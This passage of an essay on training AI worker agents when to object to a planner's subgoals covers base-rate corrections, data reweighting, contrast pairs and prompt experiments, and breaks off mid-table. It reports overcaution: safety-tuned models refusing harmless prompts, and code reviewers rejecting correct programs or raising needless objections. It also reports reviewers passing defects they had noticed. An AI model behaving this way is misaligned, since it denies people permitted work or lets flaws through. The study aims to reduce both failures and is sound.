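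Many objections happen in conversation, and experts often disguise them. In interviews after the obstetric simulations, Taylor and colleagues heard about challenges framed as questions "for my own learning", heart rates read out without comment, and a nurse who got things ready for a caesarean before the doctor had mentioned one. Leaders in the simulations realised only during the debriefing that some of their colleagues' remarks had been meant as challenges. If the person in charge can miss an objection while standing in the room, an auditor with a transcript will miss more. If the auditor counts disguised objections as clarifying questions, a worker that imitates them may learn to raise serious concerns as polite questions, which the planner may answer before carrying on.

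Colleagues also fix flaws in requests before anyone records them. If an engineer tells the planner over coffee that the billing service still uses a column, the planner never files the request to delete it, and so appears in the records to make few mistakes. A worker whose subgoals haven't been corrected in such conversations will see more flaws than the audit predicted.

Selection can push the figures the other way. Some experts see only the requests a colleague found doubtful, so their records contain an unusually high share of flaws and objections. Accident reports are an extreme case. According to *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, American investigators found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of the 37 crew-caused airline accidents they reviewed. On the ordinary flights Berman observed, by contrast, 89% of the deviations he and Dismukes followed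 up had no discernible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Someone who estimated the harm of a missed flaw from the accident reports alone would set the worker's threshold for objecting far too low.

Building a training set from only the first review score on each patch can hide objections. In 70% of the OpenStack and Qt patches with conflicting scores, the positive score came before the negative one, so the training set would record most of these disputes as approvals.

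### When the dataset sets the rate

The people who assemble a dataset sometimes fix the rate themselves. CodeReviewer, a collection of code changes from public GitHub projects, is a good example. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) gives the totals for its largest part as 2.48 million changes with a review comment and 4.31 million without, so reviewers commented on about 37%. The share ranged from 27% for projects in C to 58% for those in Ruby. (A comment isn't always an objection, since some only ask a question.)

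From the same kind of data, the researchers built smaller sets for particular tasks. To train a model to predict whether a change needs a comment, they randomly removed uncommented changes until half of the remaining changes had comments. To train a model to write comments, they kept only the changes that had one. The share of changes with a comment is therefore 37%, 50% or 100%, depending on which file a developer downloads, and the difference comes from the researchers' selection rather than the reviewers' behaviour.

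The comment-writing file contains no cases where an expert looked at a change and let it pass, so a worker trained on it can't learn when to stay quiet. The file is fine for its intended use, and *Prompting and Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Automated Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) used CodeReviewer's comments to train several of Meta's Llama models to write review comments. In two examples from the original CodeReviewer study, one of the comparison models produced "I don't think this change is needed" and "I don't think we need this". The human reviewers had made specific points, that a log message should stay visible and that a function should return an empty list. Two examples prove very little, but stock objections are about what one would expect from a model that has to write something every time.

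Less obviously, the balanced file also makes a model's flags look more accurate than they would be on the original mix. On a balanced test set, CodeReviewer's own model flagged 66% of the commented changes, and 79% of its flags were right, which implies that it also flagged about 18% of the uncommented ones. If it flagged each kind at the same rate on the original mix, where 37% of changes were commented, only about 68% of its flags would be right. At the 27% found in C projects, the figure would be 58%. A designer can correct for this only by knowing the share of commented changes before balancing, so auditors should look for the original collection or the script that sampled it.

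CodeReviewer's labels are harder to correct because the researchers treated every commented change as suspicious and every uncommented one as correct. By that definition, the reviewers caught every flaw and never objected needlessly. Measuring their actual hit rate and needless-objection rate requires fresh judgments of the code, including the code that nobody commented on.

### Good plans or frightened staff

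Suppose a payments team and a reporting team each object to about 4% of requests. On the payments team, 5% of requests are flawed and the experts object to 70% of those. On the reporting team, 30% are flawed and the experts object to only 12% of those. Both teams also object needlessly to 0.5% of sound requests. A worker that copies the payments team will rarely object because few requests are flawed, while one that copies the reporting team will let most flaws through. The judges' labels are enough to tell the teams apart.

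The records alone don't show why the reporting team's hit rate is so low. Its experts may not notice the flaws, or they may notice and keep quiet. In Schwappach and Gehring's survey, people often saw the danger and still kept quiet. Respondents rated a missed hand disinfection about as harmful as an unchecked prescription (5.68 and 5.67 out of 7), but 68% would speak up about the hand disinfection and 89% about the prescription. They also felt more uncomfortable speaking up about hand disinfection and found it harder to decide whether to do so. Staff without management duties saw about as much potential for harm as managers did, but felt more discomfort and were less likely to say they would speak up.

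Surveys of health students suggest the same. *Speaking up about patient safety concerns* reports that most of 118 nursing students had noticed specific safety concerns on their placements, but the majority said they had stayed silent, and fear of negative reactions was one of the main reasons. In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, 88.3% of 771 trainees from Colombia, Mexico and Spain had had a safety concern in the previous month, and more than a third had kept quiet in a risky situation. Recollections of what people did are better evidence than predictions of what they would do, though people probably also overstate how often they spoke up.

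Fear is only part of why people don't object. One trainee in Garber and colleagues' simulation worried about getting a job, while another wondered whether the supervisor was right. Deferring to someone with more experience is often reasonable, and a record of compliance doesn't show whether the person complied for that reason or out of fear. In the cockpit, captains caught 27.9% of first officers' deviations, while first officers caught 12.1% of captains'. The obvious explanation is reluctance to challenge a captain, though first officers' less practised monitoring might account for some of the difference.

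To find out which it was, auditors can show experts some of the flawed requests they went along with and ask privately whether they had doubts at the time. It helps to ask people in different positions. Jabaley and colleagues cite research in which doctors identified conflict in 27.8% of intensive-care cases, while the relatives and others deciding on the patients' behalf identified it in 42.3%, and they warn that an absence of reported conflict can reflect "suppression rather than harmony". Conflict is broader than objecting to a plan, but the same caution applies to a team whose records contain almost no objections. Some experts will remember doubts they didn't have, which is easy to do when something turned out badly. If they can say what bothered them and point to evidence they had at the time, they probably did notice the flaw, and the records understate what they knew.

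## Changing the training data

After auditing the records, a designer can edit them before training or correct the worker's estimates afterwards. But a worker trained on unedited records already adapts somewhat to a new workplace, and the designer needs to know how much before changing anything.

### What carries over to a new workplace

A perfect imitator copies the probability of objecting to each subgoal rather than a fixed overall rate. Like the discerning worker in the earlier example, it therefore objects less often when fewer subgoals are flawed. No correction is needed where the text makes the flaws clear.

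The old base rate matters when the text leaves it unclear whether a subgoal is flawed. Suppose the worker finds a script that builds its database queries as it runs, so the code doesn't show which columns it reads. If half of the deletion requests involving such scripts were flawed in the records, the worker will assume the next one has a 50% chance of being flawed. But that rate partly reflects how careless the original planners were, so it is too high for a more careful planner.

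### Correcting for a new base rate

The correction is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of a flaw divided by the probability of no flaw. A probability of 50% has odds of 1, and 20% has odds of 0.25. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of a flaw, given the text = base-rate odds × P(text | flawed) / P(text | sound).

The fraction at the end measures how much more often flawed subgoals look like this one than sound subgoals do. If it is the same in the new workplace, only the base-rate odds change, so

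**new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)**

Suppose 30% of requests in the records were flawed, compared with 5% in the new workflow. The base-rate odds fall from 0.3/0.7, or 0.429, to 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, so the correction factor is about 0.123. An estimate of 50% has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.123 and the corrected probability is 0.123/1.123, or about 11%.

| Estimate learned from the records | Corrected estimate |
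|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 52.5% |
| 99% | 92% |

In the earlier example, a missed flaw wastes 10 hours and the threshold for objecting is 5%. An uncorrected worker would object whenever it estimated the chance of a flaw at 5% or more, but it should object only when that uncorrected estimate is at least 30%.

Elkan (2001) proved a version of this rule for two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, already called the general formula well known and added a way to estimate the new base rate without labelling any new cases. Their method starts from the old base rate, corrects the estimate for each new case, takes the average corrected estimate as the new base rate, and repeats until the base rate settles.

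They tested the procedure on a small neural network that had learned to separate two equally common classes of artificial data. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7%. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true share. When the class made up 40% of the cases, the procedure didn't change the accuracy.

Overestimating a low base rate could matter more for a worker. If the designer thinks that 10% of subgoals are flawed when only 5% are, the corrected estimate in the example is 21% instead of 11%, which crosses a threshold of 20%. Judging a sample of the new subgoals would be safer. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) applied the same correction to forecasts of whether AI agents would succeed at their tasks, but calculated the factor from the agents'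 actual success rates. That works for diagnosing a forecast once the outcomes are known, but a designer setting up a new worker has no such results.

Newer evidence from language models suggests that the correction helps only modestly. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over options the user supplies. They used five classification datasets and artificially varied the class frequencies. Correcting without labels reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where its estimates were worst before correction. The effect wasn't statistically significant on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error much further, so a designer with time to label a few hundred subgoals should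 probably recalibrate as well.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the two workplaces differ only in the proportion of subgoals that are flawed, and that flawed and sound subgoals each look the same in both. A new kind of flaw breaks this assumption. Suppose nearly all the flawed requests in the records were dangerous deletions, while the new planner tends to weaken password rules. Password requests in the records were almost always fine, so the worker estimates a 2% chance that one is flawed. The correction lowers this to 0.25%, even if half of the new planner's password requests are flawed.

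*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a partial remedy by dividing each class into subclasses and estimating how common each has become. A designer could similarly give dangerous deletions and weak security settings separate base rates. This would help if the mix of familiar flaws had changed, but not with a flaw that never appeared in the records, because the method still assumes that only the proportions change.

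*The Null Token Knows* (2026), a paper on speech recognition and translation, points out that correcting a model's score by shifting it is exact only if the score is a calibrated log-odds. A worker trained by plain imitation fails this condition whenever its experts kept quiet about flaws, because it has learned the probability of an objection rather than of a flaw.

On the earlier reporting team, 30% of requests were flawed, and the experts objected to 12% of the flawed ones and 0.5% of the sound ones. If a request had an even chance of being flawed, these experts would object with a probability of 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.005, or about 6%. In a workflow where 5% of subgoals are flawed, the same request has an 11% chance of being flawed, and they would object about 1.8% of the time. Applying the factor of 0.123 directly to the worker's 6% gives 0.8%, less than half of the 1.8%.

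Even with the arithmetic done properly, the worker would still let through 88% of flawed subgoals. The correction adjusts the estimated likelihood of a flaw but doesn't address the experts' reluctance to speak. The designer has to change the training records to correct for that reluctance.

### Reweighting the records

The simplest change is to alter how much each record counts. Elkan describes three ways to do this: weighting, duplicating or deleting examples. If the records contain 300 flawed requests and 700 sound ones, a designer can match a 5% base rate by keeping only 37 of the flawed requests or by weighting all 300 at 0.123. Weighting is better here because deletion throws away 263 of the examples the worker most needs. If the designer does delete records, they should be chosen at random, because dropping the longest ones, for example, would change what a typical flawed request looks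 like.

Changing the training data builds the base-rate correction into training. It requires judges' labels to sort the records by whether the request was flawed. Where the text makes clear whether a request is flawed, the worker's hit rate and needless-objection rate stay about the same. In unclear cases, a lower base rate of flawed requests in the training data reduces both.

A designer without labels might instead reweight by what the expert did, for example by counting every objection five times. In the earlier audit of 2,000 requests, the experts objected to 70 of about 165 flawed requests and 30 of about 1,835 sound ones. If all flawed requests looked alike to the model, and all sound ones did too, the hit rate would rise from 42% to 79% (350/445) and the needless-objection rate from 1.6% to 7.7% (150/1,955).

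Over another 2,000 requests, this worker would catch about 60 more flaws and make about 111 more needless objections, or nearly two for each extra flaw caught. If each needless objection wastes half an hour, this crude method saves time overall when a missed flaw wastes more than about an hour, even though the worker gets no better at telling flawed subgoals from sound ones.

Elkan found that rebalancing the training data to account for some errors being worse than others should have little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He recommended training on the data as it stands and then weighting the resulting probabilities by how bad each error would be. A language model is neither a Bayesian classifier nor a decision tree, and the frequency of objections in its training data does affect how often it objects. Still, changing the weights means retraining the worker, which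 is a slow way to try different objection rates.

### Removing needless objections

The judges in the audit found that 30 of the experts' 100 objections were needless. The designer can delete those records or replace each objection with the completed task. Either way, the needless-objection rate in the records falls to zero, and the hit rate stays at 42%.

The worker won't do quite so well, because it can't always tell which objections the judges removed. In the earlier case of 50 records that looked alike to the model, the experts objected in 15. If the judges delete five of those objections as needless, 10 remain among 45 records, and the worker's probability of objecting falls from 30% to 22%. That applies to every similar subgoal, including the flawed ones. Removing needless objections therefore mainly lowers the needless-objection rate but also lowers the hit rate a little. (Giving more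 weight to experienced reviewers' comments, as Lin and colleagues did, is a milder way to favour better objections.)

The judges shouldn't know how the work turned out. If they discard an objection because the planner ignored it and the project went fine, the project's result decides what the worker learns. This brings back a form of outcome reward, although the training still looks like imitation.

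### Writing in the objections that experts withheld

When an expert has let a flawed request pass, the designer can rewrite the record so that the expert objects. The audit suggests that there are about 95 such requests, but the judges have found only the 10 in their sample. Rewriting those 10 raises the hit rate in the records from 42% to 48%. To find the rest, the judges would have to read another 1,700 requests that drew no objection.

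An option that takes less work is to leave the unread requests out of training and count each of the 200 that the judges read 9.5 times. The 10 rewritten objections then represent all 95, and the proportions are correct. But the worker learns about withheld objections from only 10 examples, and may pick up quirks of those 10 rather than anything general.

The experts who kept quiet are well suited to write the missing objections, provided they rely on evidence in the record. If an engineer knew about a problem only from a conversation at lunch, adding the objection would train the worker to raise concerns without evidence, and perhaps to make up reasons for them. The subgoal is sound given the evidence the worker has, so the record should stay as it is.

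Adding objections to the training data mainly raises the hit rate, but it also raises the needless-objection rate where flawed and sound subgoals look alike. If the designer also removes needless objections, so that every reply follows the judges' labels, the worker's probability of objecting becomes an estimate of the probability that the subgoal is flawed. The base-rate correction can then work as intended.

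There seems to be little direct evidence on adding objections to training data, but adding refusals can make a model overcautious. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 dangerous ones, paired with safe replies, mostly refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these was enough to make harmful answers much less common. With 2,000, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

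Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. If every reply in the audit followed the judges' labels, about 8% of the rewritten work records would contain objections, close to the 9% share of safety examples in the 2,000-example mix. But the work records should be less prone to the problem because they would also contain many cases where an expert complied with a similar, sound request. A designer who added only the rewritten objections to a general dataset would lose that protection.

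Bianchi and colleagues also found that the form of the requests in the training data mattered. Models trained on dangerous questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with dangerous instructions more often than models trained on dangerous instructions. Training on objections written into formal tickets may therefore carry over poorly to a workflow where the planner assigns subgoals in chat messages.

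### Adding contrast pairs

A contrast pair consists of two nearly identical subgoals, one flawed and one sound. For example, the planner might ask the worker in both cases to delete the column of old price tiers. In the flawed case, the billing service's code still reads the column, so the expert objects. In the sound case, the billing team has removed that query, so the expert deletes the column.

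If the model gives both halves of a contrast pair the same probability p of an objection, its score for the pair is log p + log(1 − p), which is at most −1.39, at p = 0.5. If it uses the difference between the halves to predict which one contains the objection, its score can approach zero. Contrast pairs can therefore raise the hit rate and lower the needless-objection rate at the same time, which the other changes to the data generally don't.

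The two halves of each pair should differ only in the evidence that matters. If every flawed half mentions billing and no sound half does, the worker may learn to object whenever it sees the word. The pairs also change the base rate, because half of their subgoals are flawed. Adding 200 pairs to the audit's 2,000 requests would raise the share of flawed requests from about 8% to 15%, roughly doubling the odds that a request is flawed. To compensate, the designer would need to halve the odds in the worker's estimates.

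Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless requests that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Bianchi and colleagues' method on three newer models, adding 1,000 refusals to 20,000 ordinary examples. Refusals of harmful requests and of harmless look-alikes rose together, and all three models ended up refusing more than 20% of the look-alikes. For part of the training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that training a model to refuse one prompt makes it more likely to refuse another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model treats the two internally.

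They also tried adding harmless look-alikes with normal answers to the training data. On the four test sets that hadn't supplied training prompts, average compliance with harmless requests rose from 72% to 77.5% in one model and didn't change in the other two. This wasn't a full test of contrast pairs, because the harmless prompts weren't near-copies of the harmful ones. It still suggests that mixing in reasonable subgoals that only seem alarming won't do much.

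Adding a separate training stage worked better. Before teaching the models to refuse, Lu and colleagues trained them to represent harmful prompts differently from harmless prompts that resemble them. Average compliance on the same four test sets rose to between 88% and 92%. The models refused harmful requests at least about as reliably as before, but they lost a little general knowledge, and the two larger models gave slightly worse answers.

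### Training the internal representations

*Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ACTOR, a method that also works on a model's internal representations. ACTOR records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at one middle layer for harmful and for ordinary requests, and takes the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". It then trains that layer to shift the activations for harmless requests away from this direction and those for harmful requests further along it. The size of each shift depends on how strongly the activations already point that way. ACTOR uses labels for the requests but no example replies, so it isn't plain imitation.

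The researchers tested it on Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model that complied with only 62% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests. Compliance rose to 90% with 10 such requests in the training data and to 91% with 50. The model still refused about 99% of harmful requests. The figure of 10 is a little misleading, because the training also used 210 ordinary requests and a whole benchmark of harmful ones.

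Plain supervised training on example replies also raised compliance, to 81%. Neither method helped much on Gemma-7b-it, where compliance rose from 72% to 77% with ACTOR and to 73% with plain training. ACTOR was also sensitive to the overall strength of the shifts, and setting that strength too high quickly made the model less safe.

A designer could try the same approach on a worker, using activations from flawed and sound subgoals to find an "objection direction". This wouldn't reintroduce outcome rewards, as long as the judges labelled each subgoal without knowing how the work turned out. But refusals may be easier to adjust this way, because the wording of a dangerous request often reveals the danger, while the flaw in a subgoal can be impossible to spot until the worker opens the billing code.

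## Changing the prompt

The easiest way to adjust how often a worker objects is to edit its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every subgoal. This takes no retraining, and a designer can try a new sentence in minutes. But the worker may then catch more flaws only because it objects to everything more often.

A rough way to tell the difference is to divide the odds that the worker objects to a flawed subgoal by the odds that it objects to a sound one. With a hit rate of 80% and a needless-objection rate of 10%, the odds are 4 and 0.11, so the ratio is 36. An instruction that only makes the worker readier to object should multiply both odds by about the same amount and leave the ratio roughly unchanged. If the instruction helps the worker tell flawed subgoals from sound ones, the ratio should rise. (When either error is rare, one or two cases can double the ratio, so small samples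 say little.)

The experiments below tested code reviewers and agents that ask clarifying questions, so they are only indirect evidence about objections. Developers had also trained those models to follow instructions, whereas a worker trained only on experts' records learns to respond to prompts like the ones in those records. If no planner in the records ever wrote "object less", adding that phrase to the prompt may have no effect.

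### Telling the worker to object more or less

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest kind of instruction on clarifying questions. They took 500 real software issues that human annotators had judged complete and had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each. An agent then received either the full issue or the summary, with one of three instructions. The neutral one told it to ask about anything critical that was unclear and otherwise get on with the work. The strongest told it that "even minor ambiguities can affect the outcome" and that it should skip questions only when completely certain.

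A question about a full issue counted as needless, and silence about a summary counted as a missed question.

| Model | Needless, neutral | Needless, strongest | Missed, neutral | Missed, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 3% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 36% | 81% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 6% | 97% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 4% | 31% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 93% | 57% | 6% |
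| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly got better at telling the two kinds of issue apart, since both of its error rates fell. Llama went from asking about nearly half of all issues to asking about nearly all of them, almost regardless of whether anything was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the middle instruction, which produced 24% needless and 9% missed questions. The strongest instruction only added needless questions.

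DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the researchers encouraged it to ask more, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. In a separate experiment, where the agents were supposed to ask every time, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to give Qwen a compulsory step in which it could output only questions. A compulsory step can therefore get a model to ask questions when encouragement doesn't, but on its own it would also produce questions when nothing was missing.

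A designer can't assume that telling two models to "object more" will affect them equally, or even in the same direction. The test was also fairly easy because the summaries looked nothing like the full issues, usually lacking their code snippets and error messages. A flawed subgoal, by contrast, can be as detailed and well written as a sound one.

### Asking for an explanation or a fix

Designers often ask a model to justify its answers, hoping this will make it more careful. For example, they could instruct a worker to explain every objection in detail and propose a corrected subgoal.

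Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this on over 700 coding tasks from three benchmarks, each with a correct and a buggy program. They asked five models whether each program met its written requirement, without letting them run the code. They asked for only a yes or no in one prompt, a verdict and a short explanation in another, and, in the longest, a verdict followed by an explanation and corrected code if the verdict was "no".

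Rejecting a correct program corresponds to a needless objection, and accepting a buggy one to a missed flaw. These are the rates on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, for the three prompts in that order:

| Model | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26%, 59%, 73% | 2%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26%, 23%, 34% | 9%, 7%, 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26%, 34%, 36% | 2%, 1%, 1% |
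| Llama 3.1 8B | 57%, 87%, 84% | 17%, 7%, 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36%, 31%, 49% | 7%, 15%, 5% |

The longest prompt raised the wrongful rejection rate above that of the yes-or-no prompt for every model on every benchmark. On MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, the rate rose from 36% to 88% for GPT-4o, 35% to 40% for Gemini, 59% to 62% for Claude, 75% to 88% for Llama and 61% to 74% for Mistral. Wrongful acceptance generally fell, though Llama accepted slightly more buggy programs on QuixBugs, the smallest benchmark. When the prompt added only a request for an explanation, wrongful rejection rose in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in 6 and didn't change in one.

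Most of this looks like a change in how readily the models rejected code. On HumanEval, the odds ratio went from 31 to 33 for Gemini, from 25 to 20 for Mistral, and from 3.6 to 2.9 for Llama. GPT-4o and Claude accepted too few buggy programs for a useful comparison.

Changing the prompt can add many needless objections for each extra flaw caught. On MBPP, the longest prompt made GPT-4o reject 267 more correct programs and accept at most 19 fewer buggy ones, or at least 14 needless rejections for each extra bug caught. Half of the programs tested were buggy. In a workflow with one flawed subgoal in 20, the same changes in the two error rates would mean about 270 needless objections for each extra flaw caught. Handling those objections at half an hour each would take more than 130 hours.

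The absolute rates are probably too pessimistic for a worker. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's official solution may reflect only one of several reasonable readings of the requirement, so some rejections that counted as wrong were defensible. But all three prompts shared this problem, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

In the longest prompt, the verdict came before the explanation, so the written explanation can't have caused the rejection. The prompt may instead have made "no" look like the expected answer, because it described at length what to do after a "no" and gave no instructions for a "yes". Jin and Chen didn't test this, but a designer could easily avoid the imbalance by asking for a reason either way.

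The explanations for wrongful rejections often sounded plausible. Of the 4,190 that Jin and Chen classified, 48% were claims of a general error in the program's logic, often without an example to show it. Another 14% relied on requirements that the task didn't contain. A planner can't dismiss objections like these at a glance, so each takes the full half hour.

Checking the stated reason helped much more than asking for one. Whenever a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions passed and behaved the same, or the fix broke a working program, they overturned the rejection. If the original failed and the fix passed, they kept the rejection. The average wrongful rejection rate fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, and the wrongful acceptance rate rose by at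 most 2.5 percentage points for any model.

Those figures overstate how well the method would work on a planner's subgoals, because the benchmark's tests nearly give away the right answer and subgoals rarely come with tests. A worker can still check some of its reasons for objecting. For example, before objecting that the billing service reads a column, it can search the billing code for that column and drop the objection if the search finds nothing.

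### Stating the base rate or the costs

A designer who knows how often the planner makes mistakes, and how much time each error wastes, might put both in the prompt. The planner's error rate should change the worker's estimate of how likely a subgoal is to be flawed. The time wasted should change only how the worker acts on that estimate, because a flaw doesn't become more likely when it wastes more time.

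Kudum and colleagues tested whether models keep the two separate. They used 720 patches, one that passed the project's tests and one that failed for each of 360 software issues. Four recent models reviewed the patches without being able to run code. In the prompt, the researchers stated an assumed failure rate, the cost of each error and the resulting threshold, and asked for both a probability of failure and a decision to accept or reject.

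| Reviewer | Average fall in estimate when the stated failure rate drops from 50% to 10% | Average movement when the cost ratio goes from 1:1 to 10:1 | Loss per issue at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4 points | 14.8 points | 2.55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.9 points | 13.6 points | 1.37 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 9.4 points | 16.9 points | 2.48 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 17.9 points | 15.3 points | 3.74 |

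Stating a lower failure rate reduced the average estimate of all four models, but perhaps not by enough. By the odds formula for adjusting to a new base rate, any estimate between 11% and 98% should have fallen by more than 9.4 points, Mistral's average drop. So unless most of Mistral's estimates were already very low, they fell too little. A designer who knows the base rate should probably adjust the estimates in code.

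A related experiment supports this. Kudum and colleagues gave the reviewers a warning or an all-clear from another system, along with that system's accuracy. If the system is right 80% of the time, a warning should multiply the odds of failure by 0.8/0.2, or 4. In 11 of 12 combinations of reviewer and accuracy, multiplying the odds in code gave more accurate probabilities than letting the reviewer adjust them.

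Reviewers' estimates got worse when the prompt stated how harmful each kind of error was. The estimates moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 points even though the patches and the evidence were the same. In a smaller matched test, three of the four reviewers gave lower estimates of failure on average after reading that accepting a bad patch was ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one. At that ratio, a patch is acceptable only if its chance of failing is below about 9%, so lower estimates let more bad patches through when they are especially harmful.

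In the last column of the table, the penalty is 10 for accepting a bad patch and 1 for rejecting a good one. Each issue has one good patch and one bad patch, so a reviewer that rejects everything loses 1 per issue. All four reviewers lost more than that. GPT-5.5 lost the most, although its estimates were the most accurate when the prompt left out the penalties. Its loss of 3.74 per issue means that it accepted the bad patch in at least 27% of issues.

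Three of the reviewers followed the stated threshold on 88–98% of patches, so most of the damage came from the estimates rather than from bad arithmetic. Mistral sometimes copied the printed threshold as its estimate. It did this for 37 of 80 patches when the other system gave the all-clear, but for none of the same patches when the prompt stated equal costs.

The researchers changed the costs and the printed threshold together, so either could have moved the estimates. Much of the movement is also ordinary variation, since repeating the same prompt moved estimates by 5 to 15 points. Changing the costs and threshold added another 4 to 7 points for three of the reviewers. For DeepSeek, the extra movement was too small to distinguish from chance.

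### Estimating first and deciding in code

The remedy is to ask the model for a probability without mentioning costs, and then have ordinary code compare that probability with the threshold. For a worker, this takes up to three steps:

1. The prompt describes the subgoal and asks how likely it is that a competent engineer who had seen the same files would want it changed.
2. Code compares the answer with the threshold that the designer worked out from the two costs.
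3. If the answer is above the threshold, a second prompt asks the worker to write the objection, with its reason and evidence. Otherwise the worker carries out the subgoal.

This also separates the request for an explanation from the decision. If the planner's costs change, the designer can edit one number without changing what the estimates mean.

Kudum and colleagues applied the 10:1 rule in code to the estimates that reviewers had given under equal costs. The loss fell sharply, to between 1.00 and 1.13 per issue, because the rule rejected at least 97% of the patches.

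In a fuller version, the reviewer gave a probability without seeing any costs, and a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave its own. A formula fitted on other issues combined the two and corrected for estimates that ran too high or too low. With equal costs, this pipeline accepted 58–68% of patches and lost between 0.69 and 0.85 per issue. On average, the loss was 0.07 lower than with the reviewer's corrected estimates alone.

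At 10:1, as in the test described earlier, the pipeline accepted nothing because the estimates were too weak. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the estimate and what happened (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass). Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 on these patches, and the best combination of reviewer and second model scored 0.22. Estimates that uninformative almost never justify lowering the estimated chance of failure from a 50% base rate to below 9%.

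A worker with equally weak estimates would have the opposite problem in a workflow where only 5% of subgoals are flawed. Its estimates would mostly stay close to 5%, below the same 9% threshold, so it would probably carry out nearly every subgoal, including most of the flawed ones.

Kudum and colleagues suggest that a single prompt could replace separate calls if the model commits to its estimate before it reads the costs, though they didn't test this. Experts rarely write down probabilities, so a worker trained only on their records may be poor at producing them.

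### Spending more effort on each judgment

Many newer models have a setting that controls how much work they do before answering, including how much they reason and how often they use tools. A designer can change this setting as easily as the wording of the prompt.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, and could read the code and run its own tests.

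| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

At higher effort, Opus caught more wrong patches without rejecting more correct ones. Its ratio of odds rose from 8 at low effort to 20 at high, which suggests it got better at telling wrong patches from correct ones. Nearly all the gain came between low and medium effort, which cost about 5 cents more per review. Haiku gained little from medium effort because its wrongful rejections more than tripled. There were only 35 correct patches, though, so each wrongful rejection moves the rate by almost 3 points.

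The wrongful-rejection rates are far below those in Jin and Chen's study, though the two aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and labels differ. But Shen and colleagues also let their reviewers run code, and their prompt allowed a rejection only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Of 232 rejections, 216 came with a concrete demonstration, such as an input and the output it produced. It seems worth trying a similar standard for a worker, telling it to object only to problems that would matter to the planner and to show the evidence.

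Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and it isn't clear how many of those were real mistakes. A model later checked the labels and judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue didn't require the behavior the stricter test checked. Without those 32, too few patches remained to show a clear benefit from high effort under the study's statistical rules.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect in its comments. More effort may therefore have changed both which defects the reviewers noticed and which they considered serious enough to justify rejection.

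### Testing an instruction before keeping it

Since the same sentence can help one model and harm another, a designer should test each new instruction on the actual worker, preferably with contrast pairs it has not seen in training. Tests made up only of flawed subgoals don't show how often the worker objects to sound ones. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), for example, measured how well coding agents ask questions on 2,250 tasks, all deliberately made ambiguous. That can show which agents ask useful questions, but not how often they ask unnecessary ones when a task is already clear.

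The designer writes one instruction at a time, runs the worker on the pairs with and without it, and compares both error rates. Suppose there are 200 pairs and two candidate instructions, "Object whenever you are in doubt" and "Before deleting or changing anything, search for other code that uses it."

| Instruction | Hit rate | Needless-objection rate | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 60% | 4% | 36 |
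| Object when in doubt | 75% | 12% | 22 |
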